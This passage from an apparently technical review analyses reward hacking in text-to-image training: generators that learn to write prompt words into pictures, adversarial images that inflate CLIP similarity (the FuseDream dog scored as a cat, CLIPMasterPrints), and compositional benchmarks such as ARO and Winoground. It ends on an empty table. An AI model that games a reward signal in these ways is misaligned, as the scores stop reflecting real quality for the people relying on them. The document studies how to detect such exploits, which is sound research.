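Wang and colleagues made that comparison while studying how to combine several abilities in one generator. They worked with specialists, copies of a generator each trained on a single reward. One was trained on GenEval's object checks, another on OCR accuracy and another on PickScore.

Two published methods, DiffusionOPD and Flow-OPD, merge specialists into one generator. The merged generator starts making a picture, and at each step training moves its prediction closer to a specialist's by minimizing

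$$\omega_i\,\lVert v_\theta(z_i)-v_\phi(z_i)\rVert^2$$

Here $z_i$ is the unfinished picture, $v_\theta$ is the change the merged generator predicts, $v_\phi$ is the change the specialist predicts, and $\omega_i$ is a weight for the step. At this stage the merged generator copies specialists rather than maximizing a reward, so it can learn their exploits from them.

Wang and colleagues tested each model on the 2,048 prompts of the PickScore benchmark, with three pictures per prompt. They sorted the prompts into four groups by the text a faithful picture should contain. They then ran an OCR program on every picture and counted a picture as containing prompt words if the detected text included two neighbouring content words from the prompt or any six consecutive characters of it.

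For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the numbers of pictures with prompt words were:

| Prompt group | Prompts | Pictures per model | Before training | DiffusionOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text expected | 1,633 | 4,899 | 21 (0.4%) | 218 (4.4%) |
| Names an object that bears text | 128 | 384 | 54 (14%) | 178 (46%) |
| Scene where text is typical | 193 | 579 | 2 (0.3%) | 44 (7.6%) |
| Asks for specific text | 94 | 282 | 126 (45%) | 159 (56%) |

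The number of matches rose by about a quarter for prompts that asked for text, and tenfold for prompts where no text was expected. The generator got better at following requests for text, but it also added text to many pictures that didn't need it.

The effect was smaller for FLUX.1-dev. Of the 4,899 pictures where no text was expected, 8 contained prompt words before training, 44 after training with DiffusionOPD, and 54 after training with Flow-OPD. For Stable Diffusion, the count after training with Flow-OPD was 66.

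The OCR program also recorded whether a picture contained any text. In the group with no text expected, DiffusionOPD raised the number of Stable Diffusion pictures with text from 166 to 699. The share of those pictures that met the rule for prompt words rose from 13 to 31 per cent, so more than two thirds still didn't meet it.

That rule excludes short words such as "fox" and "sofa" when they appear on their own. It would also exclude the string "sixx ttutttas" for the prompt "six turtles", because the two have no six characters in a row in common. The counts therefore miss some of the short and misspelled words that might earn a reward.

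Strictness also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the trained models spell better. If the original generator drew a prompt word in unreadable letters and the OCR-trained one drew it legibly, the count would go from zero to one even if both attempted words equally often. Better spelling is unlikely to explain everything, because pictures with any detected text rose fourfold, though OCR can also miss badly formed letters entirely. Wang and colleagues also used the same OCR service that had supplied the training reward, so the generator may have learned to write in a way that this service reads well.

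The group with no text expected also includes prompts for which lettering could look natural. Wang and colleagues removed prompts that name an existing entity or describe an object able to carry text, which left 789 prompts, or 2,367 pictures per model. Their own generator, StepX-OPD, produced 94 pictures with prompt words in the full group but only 20 in this narrower selection. That is 0.8 per cent of the pictures in the narrower selection, compared with 2.9 per cent of the remaining pictures in the group. Most of the 94 pictures came from the removed prompts, and some of them may simply show a name where a person would expect to see one.

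### Slogans and plain descriptions

Prompts on the internet don't always describe a scene. Wang and colleagues give fourteen examples from the narrower selection of prompts for which DiffusionOPD wrote prompt words into the image. One is "the dawn of a new day", which could easily be the title of a poster. Others, such as "The devil using a heat press" and "Pulsing aqua energy in a capsule", describe things to draw.

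To test how much phrasing matters, they wrote 100 prompts that read like a slogan or title and 100 that describe scenes with nothing to write on. Each of six models made four pictures per prompt, using four denoising steps instead of forty. In the table, TDM is a method that compresses a finished generator into one that needs fewer steps, and SFT is supervised fine-tuning, in which a generator learns from examples.

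| Model | Slogans | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator + TDM | 0.168 | 0.000 |
| SFT + TDM | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Flow-OPD + TDM | 0.675 | 0.000 |
| DiffusionOPD + TDM | 0.782 | 0.000 |
| StepX-OPD | 0.820 | 0.000 |
| StepX-OPD with precise teacher | 0.610 | 0.000 |

The figures are the share of pictures that contained words from the prompt. Before any reward training, the generator wrote words from the slogan in about one picture in six. After training, most models did so in well over half. Writing out a slogan is arguably reasonable, because a prompt such as "the dawn of a new day" gives the generator little to draw. The same is true of the nonsense strings that VQGAN+CLIP tended to spell out.

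The zeros for plain descriptions show that these models rarely wrote prompt words such as "fox" and "red sofa" next to a badly drawn animal. With 400 pictures per model, a true rate much above 0.7 per cent would probably have produced at least one match. But single short words like "fox" would not have counted, and a low rate after this much training doesn't rule out that lettering raises the reward.

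The idealized model of training pressure helps to explain why. In that model, training multiplies the odds that a picture contains lettering by $e^{\lambda\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the bonus for lettering and $\lambda$ the pressure. Between the original generator and DiffusionOPD, both compressed with TDM, the odds of writing a slogan rose by a factor of about

$$\frac{0.782/0.218}{0.168/0.832}\approx 18$$

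For the benchmark prompts with no text expected, the same calculation gives a factor of about 11. If the original generator puts lettering in one of every 10,000 pictures made from plain descriptions, multiplying those odds by 18 gives a rate of about 0.2 per cent, or fewer than one expected match in 400 pictures. The zeros are therefore compatible with a lettering bonus as large for descriptions as for slogans. A longer run could still make the behaviour visible. This estimate is rough because these models copied specialists and didn't follow the idealized formula.

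### The precise teacher

Wang and colleagues also describe a variant of their method that reduces prompt words. StepX-OPD trains a four-step generator directly from the specialists, and each of its steps covers a large part of the way from noise to picture. A specialist's prediction at the start of such a step may be a poor guide to the rest of it. The precise teacher instead follows the specialist through $K$ smaller steps and uses the average of its predictions:

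$$\bar v=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}v^{(k)}$$

On slogans, the share of pictures with prompt words fell from 0.820 to 0.610, while accuracy on requested text hardly changed (0.899 to 0.895). On the benchmark prompts with no text expected, the number of pictures with prompt words fell from 94 to 84, and in two other training configurations from 101 to 87 and from 71 to 70. The count fell every time, but chance alone would typically move counts of this size by eight to ten. The variant also didn't consistently reduce lettering overall. In one configuration, the number of pictures with any text rose from 190 to 236.

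Even without the precise teacher, StepX-OPD had 94 matches, compared with 218 for DiffusionOPD, although it learned from the DiffusionOPD specialists. Wang and colleagues present this as a reduction, but it could be partly a side effect of using four steps. Compressing the original generator to four steps lowered its accuracy on requested text from 0.529 to 0.335. The fairest comparison would have been with a compressed version of DiffusionOPD, but they didn't count prompt words on the benchmark for one. They did test a compressed version on slogans, and StepX-OPD wrote slightly more than that version did.

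### Which reward caused the writing

PickScore derives from CLIP and might have inherited its response to written words in images. The OCR reward is at least as plausible a cause, because it rewards the generator for writing words that appear in the prompt. Its training prompts all ask for text, but the generator could learn to write prompt words even when the prompt doesn't ask for text. The merged models learned from specialist models for both rewards.

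The scores of the merged models don't separate these explanations:

| Model | OCR accuracy | PickScore | Pictures with prompt words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.529 | 21.79 | 21 |
| with Flow-OPD | 0.885 | 22.66 | 66 |
| with StepX-OPD | 0.899 | 22.98 | 94 |
| with DiffusionOPD | 0.930 | 23.68 | 218 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.588 | 21.96 | 8 |
| with Flow-OPD | 0.913 | 23.50 | 54 |
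| with DiffusionOPD | 0.933 | 23.58 | 44 |

Among the Stable Diffusion models, those with higher PickScores always wrote more prompt words, but they also had higher OCR accuracy and GenEval scores. The two DiffusionOPD models have nearly identical OCR accuracy and PickScores, yet the one based on Stable Diffusion wrote prompt words five times as often. So these scores don't determine how much a generator writes, and the starting generator or the details of its training must matter a great deal.

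Some evidence suggests that the writing can increase without either suspected cause. Wang and colleagues included a version of Stable Diffusion with supervised fine-tuning for GenEval. On prompts that didn't call for text, its PickScore was the same as the original model's, but the number of pictures with prompt words rose from 21 to 40, and the number with any text rose from 166 to 283. These increases are much smaller than DiffusionOPD's, but they suggest that part of its increase could come from fine-tuning in general, or from lettering in the fine-tuning examples.

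CLIP similarity itself gives only a weak hint. Wang and colleagues report it for 750 pictures per model, a third of them from prompts that ask for text, and divide the raw figures by 30:

| Version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | CLIPScore |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 |
| OCR specialist | 0.994 |
| PickScore specialist | 1.004 |
| GenEval specialist | 1.020 |
| DiffusionOPD | 1.033 |

DiffusionOPD wrote the most prompt words and has the highest score here. If the raw figures are cosines multiplied by 100, its similarity was about 0.01 above the original's. Erasing caption words from LAION images lowered similarity by about 0.035. An effect of that size in the extra 4 per cent of pictures with unrequested prompt words would raise the average by only about 0.0014. Most of DiffusionOPD's gain therefore more likely came from better depiction and better requested text.

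The OCR specialist was far better than the original generator at writing requested text, but its CLIP similarity was slightly lower. This is surprising if correctly written words raise the score a lot. But the original generator did attempt those words, and a partly misspelled word may get much of the score increase that a correct one would. OCR training also lowered picture quality on a separate measure, DeQA, from 4.045 to 3.849, which could have cancelled out a gain from the lettering.

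The most direct evidence on the cause should come from the four specialist models, since each learned from one reward. Wang and colleagues show pictures from these models next to ones from the original generator and the two merged models. They say the comparison shows which reward the written text follows, but they never name that reward in their discussion, and their tables don't include counts for the specialists. They chose the fourteen prompts because DiffusionOPD had written text in its pictures for them. Pictures selected this way can illustrate where the behavior might have come from, but they are little help in estimating how often each specialist writes text, and they leave out every prompt on which only a specialist did.

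### Runs that would separate the causes

The easiest next step is to run the publicly released specialists on the same 1,633 prompts and apply the same matching rule, which requires no training. If the PickScore specialist wrote prompt words about as often as DiffusionOPD, PickScore alone could explain the rise. If only the OCR specialist did, the CLIP-derived reward would seem much less important.

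Neither might write much on its own. One reward could supply the skill and the other the incentive, as the difficulty of painting letters suggests. To test this, one could merge specialists in four combinations, with GenEval in all of them and the other two added or left out:

| | Without PickScore | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| **Without OCR** | GenEval only | GenEval and PickScore |
| **With OCR** | GenEval and OCR | All three |

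The most informative cell combines GenEval and PickScore without OCR, because a large rise in the count there could not come from a reward for writing. If the count rose only in the cell with all three rewards, their combination would be responsible. Each cell needs the same amount of training and at least two runs, because nobody has reported how much these counts vary between runs.

Even a clear result for PickScore would not show whether CLIP's ability to read was the reason. The people whose choices were used to train PickScore may have preferred pictures with lettering, and a preference model unrelated to CLIP could learn the same preference. One could paint over the words in the 218 DiffusionOPD pictures, then score the original and edited versions with PickScore and with plain CLIP similarity. Painting over an area without text in each picture would show how much the editing itself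 lowers the scores. This test would measure how much the words add to each score, but not whether that gain caused the generator to start writing words during training.

Testing whether CLIP's ability to read causes the written words would require training the same generator twice, once on ordinary CLIP similarity and once on a version of CLIP that can't read, and counting the written words each time. Materzyńska and colleagues made this comparison for VQGAN+CLIP with their forgetting projection, but nobody appears to have made it for a trained diffusion model.

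## Raising the score with changes that carry no meaning

Some changes raise a picture's CLIP similarity to its caption even though a person can't see them, or can see them but can't connect them with the caption. They are harder to explain than written words, which a viewer can see and guess why a reward might favour. Most of the evidence for such changes comes from experiments that optimize one picture at a time, and much less comes from trained generators.

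### A dog that scored as a cat

*FuseDream* (2021) is an early system for making pictures from text without training a text-to-image generator. It searches for a latent code (a list of random numbers plus a vector for the kind of object) that BigGAN turns into a picture with a high CLIP similarity to the prompt. Liu and colleagues, who built it, found that a plain search of this kind gave poor pictures, partly because of the CLIP score itself.

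A one-step pixel attack raised a photograph's score without visibly changing it. A search through BigGAN's codes for a match to "A photo of a cat" raised a picture's similarity to that caption, though the picture still showed a dog.

Their remedy, which turned the dog into a cat, was to maximize the average score of randomly altered copies:

$$s_{\text{aug}}(x,c)=\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[s(T(x),c)\big]$$

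$T$ is the random shifting, resizing, recolouring and partial blanking. Maximizing this average raised plain similarity about as much as maximizing plain similarity directly, but maximizing plain similarity raised the average less than maximizing it directly did. A real cat therefore raised both scores, while the exploit mainly raised plain similarity.

### Why the average is harder to fool, and what it costs

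An adversarial pattern depends on exact pixel values in exact places. A vision transformer divides the picture into a fixed grid of patches, so shifting the picture by a few pixels moves the pattern relative to the grid. Resizing the picture blends neighbouring pixel values. An adversarial change that raises the score of one shifted or resized copy may therefore lower the score of another, whereas a cat's ears and whiskers raise the score of nearly every copy.

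The straight-line estimate of how far tiny pixel changes can raise a score also shows roughly how much averaging over copies helps. If the gradients for $m$ copies were unrelated, averaging them would shrink both the typical gradient and the largest possible rise by a factor of $\sqrt m$. In the invented example where invisible changes added 0.12, they would add only 0.03 with 16 copies. Real copies overlap a great deal and their gradients are related, so averaging should protect less than this.

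Liu and colleagues report that the averaged score resisted the one-step attack. They don't report a multi-step attack, which would be a harder test. They also found that the search still got stuck at mediocre pictures even with averaging, so *FuseDream* starts by scoring 10,000 random codes and then optimizes a weighted mixture of the best few.

The most obvious drawback is the extra computation, since every copy needs its own pass through the image encoder. *FuseDream* took about three minutes per picture on a single graphics card, with 100 seconds spent on the 10,000 starting codes and 80 on the optimization. Liu and colleagues don't say how much of that time the averaging added.

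Averaging may also make the reward less informative. A score averaged over random recolouring should respond less to colour, and one averaged over random shifts should respond less to position. This would matter for a prompt such as "a red cube to the left of a blue ball". *FuseDream* could still draw a blue dog, so the reward keeps some information about colour. Liu and colleagues argue that the alterations do little harm because CLIP's training images already varied in colour and viewpoint.

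The average also depends on which random alterations each picture gets. If the scores of the copies typically vary by 0.02 around their mean, an average over 16 copies has an error of about 0.005. GRPO can turn a difference of 0.001 into a full-sized update, so it would often reinforce lucky alterations instead of better pictures. Applying the same alterations to every picture in a group would remove part of this error.

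### One image for ten paintings

An image can also have a high similarity to many unrelated captions at once. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched for a single image that would match the titles and artists of ten famous paintings, among them the "Mona Lisa" and "Guernica". At each step they raised the lowest of the ten similarities:

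$$\max_x\ \min_{k}\ s(x,c_k)$$

They tried three kinds of search. One started from a random image and followed the gradient with no limit on the pixels. Another started from an existing picture and could change each pixel value by at most 15 of 255 levels. The third searched the latent codes of Stable Diffusion's decoder without using gradients. It drew 31 candidates per round, scored them, and adjusted the distribution for the next round. The similarities from OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels were:

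| Image | Similarity to the ten titles |
|---|---|
| The painting that belongs to the title | 0.27–0.33 |
| Random noise | 0.12–0.18 |
| Unlimited pixels, with gradient | 0.54–0.55 |
| Existing picture with limited pixel changes, with gradient | 0.45–0.49 |
| Latent code, scores only | 0.32–0.38 |

Each of the three images scored at least as high as every painting did on that painting's own title. The first and last images are unrecognizable to a person. The second has some visible artefacts but still looks like the picture it started from, which is unrelated to the ten paintings.

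Freiberger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 ImageNet classes as captions. The images made with gradients outscored more than 99 per cent of the real photographs of those classes, and the one made without gradients outscored 98 per cent. The images also outscored between 74 and 89 per cent of the photographs of the 975 classes that were not used as captions. The method also worked on BLIP, SigLIP and a CLIP with a convolutional encoder, although the convolutional CLIP was somewhat less vulnerable.

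One proposed explanation for why an artificial image can score well against many captions is CLIP's "modality gap". CLIP places image vectors and text vectors in separate regions, so even a well-matched picture and caption have a similarity of only about 0.3. Natural pictures have vectors in the image region, but an artificial image can have one closer to the text region, which raises its similarity to many captions at once.

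To test this, they shifted the image vectors and text vectors toward each other, each by a quarter of the distance between the two averages. The old adversarial images then outscored only 1 to 3 per cent of the photographs. This proves little, because an image tuned precisely to one score may fail on any altered version of it. They got better evidence by optimizing new images against the shifted score. These outscored only 39 to 63 per cent of the photographs. The gap therefore seems to explain part of the weakness, but much of the weakness remains after the shift.

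In another attempted repair, Freiberger and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to assign noise and adversarial images to a special label. The existing adversarial image lost its high score, but a newly optimized one scored about as well as real photographs. A generator in training resembles the new attack more than the old one, because it keeps optimizing against whatever score it is given.

### The missing sunglasses

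The same problem appears with a modern generator, Stable Diffusion 3, in *FASTER* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The method edits an existing picture by training a small network for that picture alone. The network changes the picture's latent code to raise a chosen reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The generator's weights stay fixed.

One request was to add sunglasses to a picture. Using CLIP similarity as the reward raised the score from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared. A second method produced visible sunglasses but scored only 0.271. The failed edit therefore scored 0.085 higher than the successful one, which had gained only 0.048 over the original.

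The second method takes its direction from the generator instead of CLIP. It adds noise to the picture and compares how probable the noisy version is under a description of the desired picture, $c_{\text{new}}$, and under a description of the original, $c_{\text{old}}$:

$$E(x)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\log\frac{p_t(x_t\mid c_{\text{new}})}{p_t(x_t\mid c_{\text{old}})}\right],\qquad x_t=(1-t)\,x+t\,\epsilon$$

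Here $\epsilon$ is random noise and $t$ is its share of the mixture. In a separate trial on a picture of a puppy, Zhou and colleagues found that low noise tended to produce small local artefacts instead of sunglasses, while $t$ between 0.75 and 0.90 produced a clear pair. Heavy noise hides fine texture but leaves large shapes partly visible, which may be why the edit produced an object.

The sunglasses are a single example, chosen to show why the second method is useful. Zhou and colleagues also tested 300 face edits with CLIP similarity as the reward, and the results were more mixed. *FASTER* reached a similarity of 0.354, compared with 0.265 for the best of six other methods. It also had the highest ImageReward score of the seven. ImageReward is built on BLIP, not CLIP, so this suggests that some of the edits were real. Its HPSv2 score was the second lowest, though the differences were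 small. Zhou and colleagues don't give scores for the unedited faces, so we can't tell how much of the rise in similarity came with a real edit.

### Guidance with noise-trained CLIP

If heavy noise hides the fine patterns that an optimizer exploits, a CLIP trained on noisy pictures might be a safer guide. OpenAI trained such a model in 2021 to steer a diffusion generator while it worked. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, add the gradient of the CLIP score to each denoising step:

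$$\hat\mu(x_t\mid c)=\mu(x_t\mid c)+g\,\Sigma(x_t\mid c)\,\nabla_{x_t}\big(v(x_t)\cdot u(c)\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the unfinished picture, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and variance the generator predicts for the next step, $v$ and $u$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, and $g$ sets the guidance strength.

Ordinary CLIP had not trained on half-finished, noisy pictures, so earlier programs that used it for guidance had to alter the picture randomly and add extra loss terms to produce anything recognizable. Nichol and colleagues instead trained a CLIP on pictures with the same noise that the generator would encounter. In a visual comparison, guidance from this CLIP gave pictures of equal or higher quality without the random alterations or extra loss terms. *UPainting* (2022) later reported that ordinary image-text models can also guide a diffusion generator without noise training if the guidance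 method changes.

Noise training made guidance simpler, but apparently didn't stop the exploit. Nichol and colleagues compared CLIP guidance with classifier-free guidance, which uses no CLIP. In that method the generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and exaggerates the difference. For a given level of realism on an automatic measure, CLIP guidance reached a much higher CLIP score. Nichol and colleagues suspected that it was finding adversarial examples, so they asked people to compare pairs of pictures. They converted the votes to Elo ratings, the system used for chess players:

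| Guidance | Realism | Match to the caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free | 82.7 | 110.9 |

A difference of $d$ points corresponds to a preference rate of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$. People would therefore choose classifier-free guidance over CLIP guidance about 62 per cent of the time for matching the caption and about 71 per cent of the time for realism, although the CLIP scores implied the opposite.

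But when judging which picture better matched the caption, people would also choose one made with CLIP guidance over one made without guidance about 69 per cent of the time. CLIP guidance evidently made the pictures fit their captions better, and the CLIP score exaggerated the improvement. The votes don't show that adversarial features caused the exaggeration, because CLIP guidance might instead have produced clumsy but visible signs of the caption's subject, which a CLIP model could rate more highly than people do.

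### Recognizable pictures from CLIP alone

The image with the highest score can be a recognizable picture. Several studies use inversion, which searches for an image that fits a given caption or CLIP vector. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) argues that both recognizable pictures and noise-like patterns fit a given vector. Plain inversion typically produces the noise-like patterns, but careful optimization can produce recognizable pictures.

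*Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning* (2025) gives two examples of images made by inverting CLIP. One prompt asked for a big dog chasing a small kitten and the other for a mannequin in a black leather jacket and a gold skirt. The paper describes the results as meaningful, based on looking at these two examples. It also reports that they took fewer steps than with an earlier inversion method because the starting image was better.

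The choice of encoder also matters. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reconstructed images from their vectors, using versions of CLIP trained against adversarial images. Different random starts produced different pictures from the same vector, some of them mirrored, but they kept the content of the original image.

These results show that CLIP has usable information about what a cat looks like, and that some searches find it. A lack of such information therefore doesn't explain why the dog stayed a dog. But if a recognizable cat and a meaningless pattern can both score highly, the score alone doesn't steer an optimizer toward the cat. The outcome depends on where the optimizer starts and which changes are easy to make.

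### Pixels, latent codes and weights

An optimizer has the most freedom when it sets each pixel directly. An image of 336 by 336 pixels with three colours gives it 338,688 values to adjust, and one such image scored 0.54 or more for all ten titles. Limiting each change to 15 levels lowered the scores to between 0.45 and 0.49. Freiberger and colleagues got poor results with a limit of 10 levels or less. Fooling CLIP on ten captions with one image thus seems to require changes large enough to leave visible artefacts, whereas the *FuseDream* attack raised the score for a single caption with invisible changes.

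The search through Stable Diffusion's decoder varied a latent code with far fewer values, 7,056, and its scores were much lower. That search also had no gradient, so the smaller number of values may not explain the lower scores. *FASTER* uses the gradient on latent codes, and its similarity of 0.356 without sunglasses shows that a decoder doesn't block the exploit. The comparison is loose because *FASTER* optimized for one caption instead of ten and started from a real picture.

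The kind of latent code also matters. Stable Diffusion's decoder is half of an autoencoder, which learns to compress pictures and restore them. The decoder can turn an arbitrary code into an arbitrary-looking pattern, and the image from the ten-title search was unrecognizable. BigGAN is stricter because it learned to turn random codes into pictures of objects. A search through its codes ended with a natural-looking but incorrect image that still looked like a dog.

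The search without gradients is also relevant to reinforcement learning, because both use only scores. The search ran for 18,000 rounds of 31 candidates, or 558,000 pictures. Rodriguez and colleagues used 512 pictures per training step for their drawing model, so the same number of pictures would cover about 1,100 steps. Optimizers that use only scores can therefore find meaningless features with a realistic amount of search. However, this search used all its candidates on one image, whereas training spreads its samples over many prompts.

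None of these experiments changed a generator's weights. Training the weights should be more restrictive in one way, because the same weights serve every prompt and can't store a separate pattern for each picture. The ten-title images suggest that a generator could get around this limit by learning to add one pattern to every image, if that pattern raises the score for hundreds of captions, including ones it was not optimized for. Backpropagation would push the generator directly toward such a pattern, while reinforcement learning would first have to come across weak versions of it.

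It is unclear whether this happens in practice. The patterns in the ten-title experiment filled the whole image and replaced its content, and a faint version laid over a normal picture might barely raise the score. One could check by generating pictures with a CLIP-trained generator and the original, using the same prompts and noise, and averaging the differences over many prompts. If adding that average pattern to unrelated photographs raised their similarity to their captions, the generator would have learned a reusable exploit.

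### Transfer to another encoder

We can check whether a higher CLIP score reflects a better picture by scoring the picture with a model that the optimizer never used. An adversarial pattern fits the details of one network and may not raise the score from another, while a recognizable cat should score well as a cat with both.

*FuseDream* is a good example, although Liu and colleagues didn't present it as a test of this kind. They made pictures for 30,000 captions, then had CLIP and an older retrieval model each try to pick the right caption for each picture from 100 candidates. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

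| Pictures | Chosen by CLIP | Chosen by the older model |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.8 | 68.6 |
| BigSleep | 91.9 | 28.8 |
| *FuseDream* (best setting) | 98.5 | 66.1 |
| DM-GAN | 65.5 | 91.9 |

BigSleep searches BigGAN's codes for images that maximize CLIP similarity. Its images scored higher than real photographs when CLIP matched captions to images, but far lower when an older model did the matching. DM-GAN beat real photographs on the older model and scored below them on CLIP, because it had been trained to do well on the older model. *FuseDream* came close to real photographs on the older model, which it did not optimize. This suggests that most of its gain was genuine, though its improvement over BigSleep also reflects a better search.

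The second model may give a low score even when the gain is not adversarial. BigSleep's pictures are often unclear and unlike photographs, so a model trained on photographs may fail to recognize a subject that a person would. Comparing the pictures before and after optimization would reduce this problem, because their styles would be similar.

A high score from the second model can also mislead. In the *GLIDE* experiments, the CLIP that scored the pictures differed in size and resolution from the one that guided the generator. The guided pictures still scored higher, yet people preferred the other method's pictures. The two networks' training data overlapped, so they may have learned some of the same errors. Written words are a more serious problem for this test because most CLIP models respond to them. The second model should therefore have different training data and a different design,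 and ideally it should be poor at recognizing written words.

In their experiments on BLIP and SigLIP, Freiberger and colleagues optimized new images for each model. The results show that each model has adversarial images of its own, but not that those images transfer between models.

### Survival under cropping and blur

A cheaper test alters the picture and scores it again with the same encoder. Let $x$ be the picture before optimization and $x'$ the picture after. The share of the gain that survives is

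$$\rho=\frac{\mathbb{E}_T\big[s(T(x'),c)-s(T(x),c)\big]}{s(x',c)-s(x,c)}$$

where $T$ is a random crop, shift or blur. If the score rose from 0.20 to 0.32 but the scores of altered copies rose only from 0.19 to 0.20, one twelfth of the gain survived, and the rest depended on exact pixel values. Subtracting the altered original matters because blur lowers the score of good pictures as well.

Freiberger and colleagues blurred one square of the image at a time, covering about 5 per cent of its area. On their adversarial images, this lowered the similarity score by between 0.1 and 0.2 wherever they put the square. The scores of real paintings changed less, and by an amount that depended on which part was blurred. The information that determines the score is therefore spread over the whole surface of an adversarial image rather than tied to features in particular places, as it is in a painting.

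The image made from a latent code withstood the blur better than the other two, probably because its patterns are coarser and have more contrast. The test is therefore weaker for pictures produced by a decoder, as nearly all pictures from current generators are. It also stops being useful once a developer uses the averaged score as the reward, because optimization then favours features that survive these alterations. Large printed words would survive most of them anyway. A real improvement can also fail the test if it is small. For example, an added pair of sunglasses might fail when a crop removes half the face.

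A related check is to train a detector for adversarial images. Freiberger and colleagues trained a network to recognize them by their artefacts, and it was right 99 per cent of the time. All of the adversarial images came from one method that leaves visible artefacts, so this result is little evidence of how well a detector would work on subtler patterns or against a generator penalized whenever it is caught.

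### Human judgement

Human judgment is the closest thing to a standard, since the reward is supposed to measure what a person would see. The most useful test shows people the picture before and after optimization and asks which fits the caption better. If the CLIP score has risen sharply but people choose each picture about half the time, the gain is probably adversarial.

Raters have to be asked separately how well a picture fits its caption and how good it looks. Nichol and colleagues did this and found that CLIP guidance clearly improved the match to the caption but hardly changed realism. A single question about which picture is better would have mixed the two. Even with separate questions, raters may vote against an ugly picture on fit because of how it looks.

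The comparison also used only one guidance strength for each method, the one people had liked best in an earlier round. So it doesn't show how people would judge the pictures with the highest CLIP scores, where an exploit should be strongest. Votes are slow and expensive to collect, so a developer can gather them at a few points in a training run but not for every picture. Votes can show that a score rose without the picture getting better, but not which feature raised it. To find that out, someone has to remove the suspected feature and score the picture again.

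## Tests of word order, attributes and relations, and what they mean for the reward

A picture can also get a high CLIP score by showing the right things in the wrong arrangement. For the prompt "a red cube on a blue ball", a picture of a blue cube on a red ball contains every object and colour in the prompt. Several benchmarks measure whether CLIP can tell such scenes apart. Most of them test whether it can choose the right caption for a picture, but using CLIP as a reward requires it to choose the right picture for a caption. CLIP is weak at choosing captions and even weaker at choosing pictures.

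### Choosing between captions

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), a benchmark with more than 50,000 cases. Each case tests whether a model scores the right caption for a picture higher than one or four wrong ones.

| Test | Example of a wrong caption | Chance | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
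| Relation | "the grass is eating the horse" | 50% | 63% |
| Attribution | "the open cat and the crouched door" | 50% | 62% |
| Order, COCO captions | "green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene" | 20% | 46% |
| Order, Flickr30k captions | words rearranged in the same ways | 20% | 59% |

CLIP would score 63 per cent if it reliably picked the right answer to about a quarter of the questions and chose at random on the rest. It scored slightly lower on positions such as "behind" (56 per cent) than on verbs such as "eating" (61 per cent), with every relation weighted equally.

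Yuksekgonul and colleagues also asked why ordinary tests had missed this. They shuffled the words of every caption in two standard photograph collections and had several models match captions to photographs again. Most models did almost as well as before. The same happened when they kept the captions intact but cut each photograph into nine squares and shuffled the squares. Matching captions to photographs in such collections evidently requires little more than knowing which things are present, and CLIP is trained to do this kind of matching.

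Many of ARO's wrong captions are absurd or ungrammatical, so a model can reject them without seeing the picture. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the captions from ARO and two similar benchmarks to two text-only models, one that rates plausibility and one that rates grammar. On nine of ten tasks, a text-only model beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

CLIP's low scores on ARO are still evidence of a weakness, because CLIP had the same clues available and did badly anyway. Later improvements are more doubtful, because a model fine-tuned to do better on ARO may have learned to recognize odd captions without learning anything about the picture.

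To remove these clues, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent, sensible wrong captions and checked by hand that each was wrong for its picture. They also scored every right and wrong caption with the two text-only models, and discarded cases until the wrong caption scored higher as often, and by as much, as the right one. A text-only model then cannot use these clues to beat the 50 per cent expected by chance.

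The result, SugarCrepe, has 7,512 cases. Hsieh and colleagues concluded from it that all the CLIP models they tested still lack compositional understanding. They also found that earlier work had hugely overestimated the benefit of training CLIP on deliberately altered captions.

Most SugarCrepe cases are still easier than the cube and ball example. The wrong caption replaces a word in 3,846 cases and adds one in 2,754, so a scorer that only checks which words fit the picture could get these right. Only 912 cases, or 12 per cent, swap two objects or two attributes already in the caption. The overall SugarCrepe score is therefore a poor measure of whether a model can match each colour to the right object.

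Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the weakness persists in the encoders people use for scoring. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) chose six pictures as illustrations, each with a right and a wrong caption, and OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scores the wrong one higher for five of them. A small student project tested CLIPScore on 100 pictures from COCO and SugarCrepe, with six altered captions written for each. CLIPScore ranked the true caption first in 36 per cent of cases, but in only 17 per cent when the captions differed in a spatial relation, where guessing would give 14. The largest recent encoders may do better, but that doesn't help a developer whose reward is still CLIPScore with its original weights.

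### Choosing between pictures

Of these benchmarks, only *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) also tests the choice a reward has to make. It contains 400 examples, each with two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order. One example pairs "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" with "some plants surrounding a lightbulb". Four experts wrote the captions and picked the photographs from a commercial library.

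Call the photographs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and their captions $c_1$ and $c_2$. A model earns the text score for an example if it picks the right caption for both photographs:

$$s(x_1,c_1)>s(x_1,c_2)\quad\text{and}\quad s(x_2,c_2)>s(x_2,c_1)$$

It earns the image score if it picks the right photograph for both captions:

$$s(x_1,c_1)>s(x_2,c_1)\quad\text{and}\quad s(x_2,c_2)>s(x_1,c_2)$$

The group score requires all four comparisons to be correct. A model that assigned random similarities would earn each of the first two scores a quarter of the time. It would earn the group score one time in six, because the two correct pairs would need the two highest similarities of the four.

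| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
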